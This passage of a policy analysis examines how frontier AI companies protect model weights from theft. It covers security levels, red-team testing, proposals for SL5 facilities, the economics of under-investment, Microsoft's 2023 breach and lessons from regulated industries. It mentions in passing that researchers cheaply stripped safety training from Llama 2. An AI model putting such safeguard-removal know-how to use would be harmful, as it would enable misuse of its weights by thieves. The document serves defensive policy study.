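The recommended testing gets harder with each security level (SL). At SL2, an accredited outside firm tries to break in. At SL3, the company hires an elite team, pays for complicated attacks, and gives the team its designs, its code and an employee's login. The testers attack each independent layer separately, and if any layer fails, the company must treat its whole security as having failed. At SL4, the testers must have experience with foreign intelligence services. The company also plants software beside the model weights to keep trying to reach the internet, and has people try to smuggle data out.

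Passing such a test is still limited evidence, because it shows only that one team did not succeed in the time it had. A state attacker may have years, and tools that no commercial tester owns. SL5 has the least evidence behind it. In the Task Force's draft, a company's own security chief certifies that its buildings meet the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

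### Nevo's proposal and the draft SL5 standard

Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has also proposed a national programme to make SL5 possible. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls for the White House to coordinate work in five areas over two to three years.

- For software, the NSA would pass on techniques for auditing code to AI companies and the largest cloud providers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools that rewrite insecure programs and methods for proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended.
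- For hardware, the government would share technology that protects chips against tampering, some of which it has so far kept to itself. It would also pay for research, map the supply chain and perhaps stockpile critical parts.
- For personnel, CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would design screening for staff with sensitive access. This might need changes to employment law, for which Nevo sees a precedent in the rules for nuclear plants.
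- For facilities, the Defense or Energy Department would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites, then build full-scale SL5 data centres. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories.
- For security operations, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter with the methods of a real state attacker, and require companies to fix critical flaws quickly. The intelligence agencies would also collect and share more information about threats to AI companies.

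The only cost figure for this programme is "tens of billions" for the full-scale data centres. Nevo does not explain how he arrived at it, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. He gives no costs for the other four areas and no completion date for the data centres, which could be built only after successful pilots. Two to three years would be quick even for the rest of the programme, given that the RAND report suggested in 2024 that the critical measures against the most capable states might take about five years.

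Nevo mainly argues that the country should have the option of SL5, even if it never uses it. Companies could adopt the tools later, voluntarily or because a law required it, and he argues that developing them does not in itself slow AI down. That last claim is fairly convincing for work inside government laboratories, but less so for chip designers and company engineers, who would have to take time away from other work. A great deal of money would also have to be spent before anyone uses SL5, because the buildings and chips take years to develop.

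The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is working towards the same option. It aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a company to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. The acknowledgements in the March 2026 draft list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, though this does not mean that they endorse the contents.

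The draft turns RAND's outline into a design. A company would put its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network could link several sites, including offices, over lines that each pass through encryption devices from two manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic. Inside this network, each copy of the weights would sit in a "weight enclave" within a single building. Only code that the company had tested and signed could run there, and hardware would limit how much data could leave. Experiments written by AI models would run outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the wider network.

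The draft covers only measures that a company has to start years in advance. It doesn't include a number for the cap on outgoing data or a cost estimate.

Ordinary companies cannot buy some parts of the design. The NSA certifies a stronger class of encryption device than the draft requires, but only the government and its contractors can get it or use a Pentagon programme for trusted chip manufacturing. These restrictions, along with the limits of private vetting, support RAND's view that reaching SL5 will probably require help from the national security agencies.

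### The cost to research speed

The security rules directly cause some delays. At SL3, staff must wait for a security review before taking sensitive actions. Popular tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to rebuild them or use them only on an isolated computer. At SL4, widely used machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so many other programs. The security team can also veto product and network decisions. At SL5, a failed service stays offline if repairing it would violate a security rule.

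The enclaves in the Task Force's design would change daily work more. Researchers often try a few lines of code on a model, look at the result and try again. Thiergart and colleagues forbid this inside an enclave, where all code must first be tested and signed. A company that spreads one training run over several sites would have a bigger problem, because the enclaves are not allowed to connect directly and large transfers must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates once a day by courier, but they accept that training across sites may prove infeasible.

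Estimates of how much stronger security would slow research still rest on expert opinion. Neither RAND nor the Task Force timed a team's work before and after the change. Nevo and colleagues' experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that were expected to substantially harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Their sharpest dispute was over limits on outgoing data. Some called them an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a limit of 10 kilobytes a second would allow roughly 2,500 tokens a second. That is plenty for a small research group reading a model's answers, but far too little for a public service with millions of users.

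Companies can reduce the burden by changing where work is done. If they process results inside the enclave and send out only a summary, a tight limit on outgoing data matters less. Well-designed interfaces also let many researchers use a model without access to its weights, so a short access list hinders them less. Nevo and colleagues expect such interfaces to reduce the trade-off considerably, but this too is a judgement.

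Pilot sites could replace some of these judgements with measurements. The sites Nevo proposes would run finished models but not do the main training of new ones, so they would provide more evidence about the cost of using a model under SL5 than about the cost of developing one.

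## Why companies may spend too little on security

A company will normally buy security only as long as it pays for itself. The argument for a mandate is that everyone else needs the company to buy more than that. Two former employees of frontier AI companies made this argument in 2024. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team and was by then running Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, made it in a talk in February. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it more forcefully that summer in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*.

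The argument that companies may spend too little on security has four premises, drawn from more than one source. Most of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the company. A company that slows down for security falls behind its rivals. Customers and investors cannot see how good a company's security is. No private firm can defend itself against a determined state without help.

### Who bears the loss

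Ladish and Aschenbrenner worry less about the developer's lost business than about what a thief would do with the model. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model with public weights, for a few hundred dollars, and anyone with stolen weights could try the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief lacks a developer's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China steals a model that can automate AI research, and the United States loses its lead and the time it needed to make such systems safe. The victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would bear losses that never appear in the developer's accounts.

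*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) derives a mild version of this effect mathematically. It considers a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms and bargains with each over the fee. Making the model safer reduces the firms' costly accidents, but the developer recovers only part of that saving through higher fees, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. The paper covers small accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. The firms it considers all pay the developer, but the victims of a stolen model may never have been customers, and the developer can't charge non-customers higher fees to recover what better security saves them.

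The main objection is that the companies already have strong reasons to guard their most valuable property. OpenAI, for example, tightened its security without any law requiring it to. According to the Ukrainian outlet Babel's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the company began restricting staff access to sensitive work in the summer of 2024 and sped up its security work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. Employees developing the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also moved much of its technology onto computers with no internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some doors and, to protect its model weights, allowed only specifically approved outside connections.

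Aschenbrenner gives another example that weakens his own argument. People at quantitative trading firms have told him they could give away their firm's whole advantage in an hour-long conversation, yet these firms keep their secrets.

Companies have a commercial reason to prevent thefts that would hurt their own business. A trading firm bears nearly the whole loss from a leaked strategy, so it has reason to spend about the right amount on protecting it. OpenAI sped up its security work when a commercial competitor appeared. But an intelligence service that copied a model's weights and used them in secret might not take a single customer from the developer, so developers have the least commercial reason to guard against the attacker that governments fear most.

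Ladish accepts that the incentives are real and thinks they could get companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5. In February 2024 he guessed that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. The December 2026 ratings put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. This fits his prediction, but it would also fit companies that are still moving to higher levels.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the source of the disagreement. Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 4 per cent. Its expected yearly saving is then 6 per cent of whatever a theft would cost.

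If a security measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of a theft by 6 percentage points, it is worth buying only when a theft would cause losses of more than about $16.7 billion ($1 billion divided by 0.06). A company that would lose $5 billion in a theft declines the measure, because it would save an expected $0.3 billion a year. But if the losses to everyone, including the company, total $100 billion, the measure saves an expected $6 billion a year and is well worth its cost. If the company's own loss would exceed $16.7 billion, it buys the measure anyway, and a law requiring it would change nothing. If all losses together came to less than $16.7 billion, the measure would cost more than it saved, and a law requiring it would do harm.

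So the argument for compulsion holds only if the company's own loss is below $16.7 billion and the total loss is above it. The first condition may not hold. If a company is worth, say, $500 billion, that loss is just over 3 per cent of its value, and a theft that let a competitor sell the same model could easily cost that much.

On the other hand, the company still has its model after a theft, and it may replace that model within months. Much of the damage to its reputation also depends on the theft becoming known. Suppose the company would lose $20 billion if the theft became public and nothing if it did not. If one theft in four becomes public, the expected loss is back to $5 billion and the company declines the measure. The true share may be lower. Ladish says that most targets on leaked NSA lists have never appeared in public reports of breaches, and infers that most attacks by states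 go undetected.

Instead of ordering the measure, the law could make a careless developer pay the victims, which would raise the developer's own loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers would be too poor to pay damages, the usual reason liability fails to deter. But a victim would have to prove that a stolen model caused the harm, which could be difficult because the thief may be a foreign state that hides both the theft and the use. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to liability for frontier AI in general because judges and juries without particular expertise would write the first standards. Liability would probably shift some of the other $95 billion to the company, but nobody can say how much.

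### Losing ground to rivals

The measure in the example costs only money, but tighter security also slows research. Suppose the delays drive another $2 billion of business a year to competitors. The measure would then cost the company $3 billion, and the company would buy it only if its own loss exceeded $50 billion. Most of the extra $2 billion is not a loss to the public, because the customers get a similar service from another company.

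Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. He argues that a measure that slows research by 10 per cent might badly hurt a company that adopted it alone, while the country would gain if every company adopted it. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take around a third of an AI company's whole budget, which few companies would spend alone, though he says he has no well-calibrated estimate. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, also expects tighter controls to make OpenAI and Anthropic less competitive and to carry a real economic cost, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper.

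A mandate would burden every American company equally, but it would not bind Chinese ones. If American research slows by 10 per cent and Chinese research does not, the gap narrows. Aschenbrenner argues that America is better off working at 90 per cent speed and keeping the resulting advantage than working at full speed and having everything stolen. That is convincing if everything would be stolen. If a theft succeeds only once every few years, or if the required measures stop only some thefts, the slowdown could hurt the country more than the added security helps it.

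His argument about timing is better. He thinks the government will eventually demand this security anyway, and that a company that has to introduce it all at once will lose more time than one that has built it up gradually. This is partly a forecast about politics, but designing chips and constructing secure buildings takes years, which supports his argument.

Competition can also lead firms to spend more on safety. In Tsoy's model, the firms that buy access to the AI model invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. They have this incentive because they pay for their own accidents, but a developer may not pay for the harm done when a foreign state steals its weights.

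### What customers and investors can see

A company with better security could charge more if buyers could tell the difference, but they mostly see published policies and the occasional breach. Even the specialists behind the December ratings may not have seen inside Anthropic's systems.

Markets have ways around this problem. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify its controls. It can also buy insurance, and an insurer that would have to pay for a theft has reason to inspect the company and charge it more if it is careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* presents this ability to gather information as one advantage of leaving regulation to insurers.

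Insurers would struggle to price coverage for stolen model weights, because they normally set prices from past claims and no theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. Customers may also focus on the wrong risk. A bank that uses Claude suffers if its own files leak, but hardly at all if a foreign intelligence service copies the model. Better information about security might therefore lead AI companies to spend more on protecting customer data and no more on protecting the weights.

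Investors care about the weights because they own part of them, but they bear only the company's share of the loss. In the worked example, even investors who knew every detail of the company's security would want it to decline the measure if the company's own loss was below $16.7 billion.

### Facing a state alone

Aschenbrenner writes that protection against an all-out effort by China "will only be possible with government help". He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a crash security programme by private companies, China could probably still steal model weights if it made that its top priority.

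Ladish says that a company needs testers as good as a leading intelligence service to know whether its defences would stop one, and he thinks such testers work for governments. State attackers also do things that hired testers are not allowed to do, such as placing a spy on the staff or threatening a supplier's employees. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the government holds intelligence about attackers that could help companies defend themselves.

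The obvious objection is that the government has been hacked itself. Chinese hackers stole 22 million of its personnel records, including the intimate details that people disclose to get a security clearance. They also stole plans for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors first. Ladish gives both examples himself and adds that many of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies, which can pay them more. He concludes that the government and the companies have to work together, because each has skills that the other lacks.

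This is fair, but for SL5 it is a better argument for helping companies than for compelling them. It still leaves room for a mandate covering what companies can already do, and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, seems to want one. She told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to", as Gupta reports. According to World Journal's account of the same article, experts blame the present gaps on cost, competition and a lack of government involvement. A mandate could address cost and competition, but it would not by itself provide government help.

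### Microsoft's email breach

Self-interest may not be enough to make companies invest adequately in security. Microsoft is rich, sells security products and has the American government as a customer, yet a Chinese hacking group broke into its email service in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security, explained why in unusual detail in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

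The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016. Microsoft's servers used such keys to sign tokens, which show that a user has logged in, so anyone with the key could forge them. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government email too. The hackers could open essentially any mailbox on the service. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

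Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and stopped after that process led to a major outage that year. It also had no alarm for aging keys. The decision to stop replacing keys fits the argument that companies under-invest in security. An outage annoys paying customers the same day, while an old key might never cause trouble, and if it did, much of the damage would be to others.

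The case also supports the premise about what customers can see. The State Department detected the intruders in a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department did not have that licence, so it could not fully reconstruct its own breach. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post explaining how the hackers had probably stolen the key. It soon realised it had no evidence that the key had ever been in the file it blamed, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had stolen the key.

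The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and the intrusion preventable. It also found that other large cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected this attack. Google had rebuilt its login system after Chinese hackers broke into the company in 2009, and Amazon and Oracle had their own ways of making stolen or forged passes less useful. The Board does not attribute these improvements to any legal requirement. The same market produced both good and bad security, so the under-investment argument describes a tendency with large exceptions.

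Being a victim of hacking did not prompt Microsoft to take enough care over security. Andrew Harris, a Microsoft employee, told ProPublica that he had found a serious flaw in one of the company's products in 2016 and that the company rebuffed his warnings for years. Russian hackers then used the flaw in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020 and reached several federal agencies. In 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys.

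Microsoft changed a great deal after the 2023 breach. It launched a security programme that November, before the Board reported. In May 2024 it expanded the programme to adopt the Board's recommendations and tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort by then at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. At an assumed $200,000 per engineer per year, that comes to more than $6 billion. Microsoft also says it has moved about 95 per cent of the machines that sign passes for its business login system to confidential computing. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as fully met, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress.

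These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a large technology firm can be pushed to act without a legal duty. A public disaster, a scathing official report and questions from Congress pushed this one. The AI companies may never face the same pressure, because the State Department could see intruders in its own mailboxes, while a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic has no way to notice that someone has copied the weights.

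### What the companies have promised

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised to protect unreleased model weights by strengthening cybersecurity, running a programme to detect insider threats, and giving access only to staff who need it. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own publications showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for the security of model weights. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any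 points for weight security.

The scores show that for most signatories the public cannot tell whether the promise was kept, and the White House had set up no way to check. A zero does not mean that a company did nothing. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company may have security reasons for keeping its defences quiet, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

The companies' own frameworks are more specific and tie security to a model's abilities. In Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies also promised to manage severe risks and to be open with governments about how they do it. Some of these commitments have led to real changes, such as the controls Anthropic introduced with ASL-3.

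But a company can change a rule it wrote for itself, as Anthropic did with its promise about insiders just before it activated ASL-3. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set out security levels from 0 to 4 and, by Aschenbrenner's reading, admitted that the company was at 0. That admission was candid, but it did not itself improve the company's security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers have made no public security commitments at all, and voluntary rules do nothing about them.

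Employees who see their company break a promise also have little legal protection if they report it. CSET cites an open letter in which current and former staff of AI companies complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. Breaking a voluntary commitment is usually legal, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. CSET suggests giving employees a secure line to a government body for reporting such cases and legal protection from retaliation.

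## How a security mandate is built and whether mandates work

The companies that signed the White House commitments could neglect the security of their model weights without penalty. A mandate would change that, but a law that only told companies to protect the weights would achieve little. Someone also has to define adequate protection, check whether companies have it, and act when they don't. American regulators have done this in other industries for decades, with mixed results.

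### RAND's study of other industries

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared security regimes that already apply to American companies. They count seven but list eight, covering nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health data, payment cards, cloud services sold to the government, and government contractors (two sets of rules). In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at an AI company at the time.

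The researchers chose the cases for their variety and found little public data on how secure the regulated companies are, so they drew no firm conclusions about which kind of regime gives the best security. Their main claim is that companies comply less when any of four elements of a regime is weak: an institution able to run it, the security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The study is therefore more useful for understanding why companies ignore security rules than for judging whether following those rules keeps attackers out.

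These regimes began for different reasons. The electricity industry needed common rules because one careless utility can cause failures at neighbouring ones. Congress regulated nuclear and chemical plants because a failure there would mostly hurt other people. The contractor rules protect information that belongs to the government. The case for an AI mandate rests mainly on harm to others, but the electricity argument applies too. If three companies have models of similar ability, a thief can steal from the least protected one, so good security at the other two does not help much.

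### What the law demands, and from whom

A regulator needs legal authority before anything else. After a blackout in 1965 left more than 30 million people without electricity, American and Canadian utilities set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body. Its rules were voluntary, and some utilities didn't follow them. In 2005, two years after an even larger blackout, Congress gave NERC the authority to penalise companies, which NERC had asked for. A regulator also needs enough staff. The US government's approval programme for cloud services became so slow that some federal agencies used unapproved services instead.

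The requirements can prescribe a measure or a result. To stop a thief from copying model weights, for example, a law could require hardware that limits outgoing data to 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. Inspectors could check that quite easily, but the limit might be wrong for a particular company. Or the law could require that no state attacker be able to copy the weights, and let the company choose how to prevent it. A breach of this requirement can be observed, but nobody can confirm that a company has met it. In practice, regulators who require results review a written security plan and decide whether it is good enough.

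Mitch and colleagues propose an AI law that combines the two approaches. It would prescribe a baseline at about SL3 and set required results at about SL3 to SL4 for the most powerful models. That division makes sense, given how much RAND's earlier experts disagreed about the higher levels. The law would not require SL5, but their alternative scheme, which would apply only to companies that want to sell AI to the government, would require it for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. Companies may still be unable to meet that requirement.

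A law also has to define which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a wider debate over whether AI regulation should focus on models or on their uses. For theft the choice is fairly easy, because a thief will ignore rules about use, so the duty has to fall on whoever holds the weights. Mitch and colleagues sort developers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models.

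| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | Over 10²⁶ | Plan for defence against states, regular audits, government break-in tests, continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Plan for the baseline measures, yearly audits |
| 3, low risk | Under 10²³ | Registration, baseline measures, self-certification |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 1 trillion weights, all active, would cross the upper threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can therefore calculate before training which tier a model will fall into, and a cloud provider's records can confirm it. The thresholds are only illustrative, and the lowest tier has no minimum. Taken literally, the rules would require even a student who trains a tiny model to register it and meet a baseline of about SL3.

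Training operations are an imperfect measure of danger, because better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a company that distils a rival's model may need far fewer. One advantage of the measure is that it would put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reportedly share their weights, in the same tier, whereas a test of the public version would partly measure its filters.

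A threshold based on capability would track the danger more closely. But a model has to be tested before the threshold can be applied, and it needs protection while it is still in training. A company also cannot wait for test results before it orders the buildings and chips for SL5. A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small firms, but it would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. The best arrangement is probably to use a low computing threshold to make developers report early, and then use capability tests to set how much protection they need.

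### Checking and punishing

Self-assessment is cheap, and regulators who cover thousands of firms often rely on it. Private auditors cost more, and they have a conflict of interest if the company chooses its own auditor, as it would under the scheme that Mitch and colleagues propose for government suppliers. Private audits can also be unreliable. Independent researchers tested the scanning tools that payment-card assessors use and found that some missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

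Government inspectors don't rely on the companies they inspect for business, but they need funding and expertise. Under the proposed AI mandate, they would visit the companies and interview staff. The NSA or CISA could run the break-in tests. Companies would report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and employees could report violations confidentially. The advocacy group ARI also wants independent checks on whether developers meet minimum federal standards (ARI 2026).

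Mitch and colleagues also sketch a scale of fines. A late incident report would cost $100,000 to $500,000, and repeated failure to implement core controls would cost up to $10 million. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and rise by, for instance, $5 million a day. They suggest capping total fines, such as at 2 per cent of annual revenue, to avoid ruining a company.

The invented company from earlier declines a $1 billion security measure because the measure would save it only $0.3 billion a year. Declining leaves it $0.7 billion a year ahead, so a $10 million fine would not change its decision, but the daily fines might. If its revenue is $50 billion, the fines are capped at $1 billion and reach that cap after 198 days. However, if the company thinks it has only an even chance of being caught, the expected fine is $0.5 billion, which is still less than the $0.7 billion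 it gains by declining the measure.

Stopping the company's operations would be a heavier penalty: with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would lose about $137 million in sales a day, more than 27 times the daily fine. A shutdown would also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong, so a regulator might be unwilling to order one, and companies might stop fearing it. Halting only new training would spare the customers but leave the existing weights no better protected.

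In the regimes RAND studied, regulators seldom punish. They usually begin with a plan that lists the faults and sets deadlines for fixing them. The proposed AI law would do the same, allowing 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones. This approach is reasonable for a company that is trying to comply, but 30 days is a long time to leave open a flaw that could let someone copy the weights in a few hours.

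### Nuclear plants

Running a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can suspend or revoke it. The NRC bases its security rules on a defined attacker, described in its regulation on the "design basis threat". The regulation describes well-trained people who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons, may attack at several points and may have help from an insider. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The public text gives only these general features, and the details are secret. Each plant writes a security plan against this threat and submits it to the NRC.

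The NRC then tests the plant with a mock attack at least once every three years. A team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the plant's guards try to stop the team while inspectors watch. Between these exercises, plants report performance figures and security events, and the NRC focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. It also publishes its enforcement actions.

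An AI law could work in much the same way, because RAND's attacker classes already define specific threats. The law could require companies to withstand an OC4 operation, and a government team could test them by trying to steal a dummy file from the system that holds the weights. But a realistic test would be hard to stage. A mock assault on a power plant is over quickly, whereas an OC4 attacker may spend months inside a network, so a two-week test could miss the most important weaknesses.

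Another NRC rule undermines the comparison, because it exempts nuclear operators from taking specific measures against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. Even in one of the country's most strictly regulated industries, defence against hostile states is mainly the government's job. Requiring AI companies to keep out foreign intelligence services would therefore hold them to a higher standard in this respect than nuclear operators. That is a good reason for a mandate to define carefully the threat companies must guard against and to specify who must deal with anything worse.

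### Defence contractors

The Defense Department's contracts require suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information to protect it with the measures in NIST's Special Publication 800-171. For years the department let contractors attest to their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found they did not consistently follow the rules. Some failed at basic tasks, such as setting up multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, or dealing properly with known software flaws.

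Contractors could keep their contracts by claiming to comply, and usually nobody checked. Honest competitors had to pay for the security and then bid against firms that hadn't paid for it.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under its October 2024 rule, companies with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year. Many companies that must meet the 110 requirements of 800-171 need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years. Government assessors check a smaller group that handles the most sensitive projects. A contractor without the required status is ineligible for the contract.

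The audit appeared in July 2019, but the department didn't start writing CMMC into contracts until November 2025, with outside certification to follow a year later. An AI law that began with self-assessment and waited for it to fail could lose as much time, while companies trained several generations of models. The certificates also show only that an assessor found the required controls, most of which would belong at SL3 or below, not that a state attacker would fail.

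### Hospitals

The security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related firms. It requires each to analyse the risks to its patients' electronic records and choose safeguards to match. The original rule made some safeguards compulsory and others, including encryption, "addressable". An organisation could use an alternative to an addressable safeguard, or sometimes do without, if it documented why the measure was unreasonable in its case. The rule had to suit both a large hospital chain and a village dentist, so it needed some flexibility. But small providers struggled to do the risk analysis.

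The Department of Health and Human Services rarely checked compliance. In the early years it relied mostly on self-assessment and audited organisations only after a complaint or a breach. When it began to audit a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent, while breaches and complaints rose. At one point it had 60 investigators for a million organisations, or more than 16,000 each. In 2024 the department's inspector general concluded that the audits were too narrow to show whether patient records were well protected.

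An AI regulator would have a much easier job in this respect, because it would oversee perhaps a dozen companies and could know each of them well. But the health department's public website lists breaches that affect more than 500 people, and patients can complain if their data turn up elsewhere. An AI regulator would lack this source of information, because customers are unlikely to report the theft of a model.

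### Whether compulsion reduces breaches

Hospitals are also the most closely studied case of compulsory security, because detailed records exist of the security products they bought and the breaches they reported. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) used data on 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009. It separated security that an organisation bought before any failure from security it bought afterwards. It then estimated how each kind of spending and the presence of a legal requirement related to the rate of breaches.

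In a version of the analysis that valued security products at market prices, each unit of spending before a failure was associated with a 4 per cent lower breach rate where no law applied, but only about 0.9 per cent where one did. Spending after a failure had no clear effect. Kwon and Johnson conclude that early investment is more effective when it is voluntary than when it is compelled. They suggest that organisations learn more from choosing their own defences than from buying what a regulator wants.

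The same table shows that, for an organisation with no security spending, the presence of a law was associated with a 79 per cent lower breach rate. The law was associated with a reduction of 1.550 in the logarithm of the breach rate, and each unit of early spending offset 0.032 of that reduction. An organisation would therefore need more than 48 units of early spending (1.550 divided by 0.032) before the law was associated with a higher breach rate. The results show that additional spending did less where a law applied, not that compulsion backfires. Additional spending could also do less if the law had already brought about the easiest improvements.

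The finding is also not very firm. On the published figures, the effect of the law on spending is less than two standard errors from zero, so it could be partly chance. Organisations under a law may also have differed from the rest in ways the model did not control for. Kroll (2014), a firm that sells security services, describes a related study by Kwon and Johnson. In that study, complying with rules such as HIPAA helped the worst hospitals, but hospitals that kept a security plan and updated it regularly got far more from their spending.

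A larger study, however, found that hospitals with more security technology were more likely to have a breach. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, counted how many of ten security technologies each of more than 5,000 American hospitals used from 2005 to 2013. The hospitals had 938 breaches in that period. The researchers had expected more technology to mean fewer breaches. Better equipped hospitals may have had more partly because they were bigger targets or better at detecting intruders.

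Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk had changed. Risk levelled off after 2006 in the first group but kept rising in the second. By 2013, the model's predicted yearly chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher in the second group. Drawing on theory, the researchers labelled the first group "substantive" adopters, which they think built technology into daily work, and the second "symbolic" adopters, which they think adopted it largely for show. They did not observe whether any hospital's security was for show. Because the model sorted hospitals by breach risk, the higher risk in the "symbolic" group is expected. The more useful finding is that smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in that group.

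Neither hospital study tests the effect of a penalty. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) comes closer by comparing American state laws on what a company must do after a data breach. Some states let customers sue, and some excuse companies from telling customers about a breach in certain cases. The study looked for further breaches, up to 2016, at firms that had already had one. It compared each firm with itself as the law changed, which removes lasting differences between firms. The stricter policies cut later breaches by up to 50 per cent, depending on the policy.

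The explanation is the same as in the worked example. Suppose a company spends *e* on security, its chance of a breach is *p(e)*, and a breach costs it *c*. The company does best when the last dollar it spends reduces its expected loss, *p(e) × c*, by one dollar. If a law raises *c*, more spending pays for itself, so the company spends more and has fewer breaches.

The effect may be smaller than 50 per cent, because that figure is the largest among several policies and the data include only breaches that became public. A company that faces lawsuits has more reason to keep a breach quiet, so some of the decline may be in reporting. Buckman and colleagues also studied laws that punish failure, not laws that prescribe security measures. Laws that punish failure deter neglect only when somebody discovers the breach, which may rarely happen when a state copies a model.

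Electricity should be a better test, because the rules are compulsory, auditors enforce them and states are among the likely attackers. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) argues that NERC's audits and fines impose a discipline that voluntary standards alone do not. That is plausible, but more discipline does not necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. *The effect of the NERC CIP standards*, by an author at Idaho National Laboratory, notes that companies had spent considerable money on the rules and asks whether any data support the belief that they made the grid more secure.

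Incident reports cannot settle whether the grid's security mandate works. In 2018 the federal energy regulator (FERC) ordered NERC to extend compulsory reporting to attempts to get into protected systems (Federal Register, *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards*). Yet *A Collective Effort to Share Malicious Cyber Activity Benefits All*, published by MRO, one of the grid's regional reliability bodies, counts only three reportable incidents in 2023. The low count could mean that the defences work, that companies fail to notice intruders, or that the definition of a reportable incident excludes most attacks.

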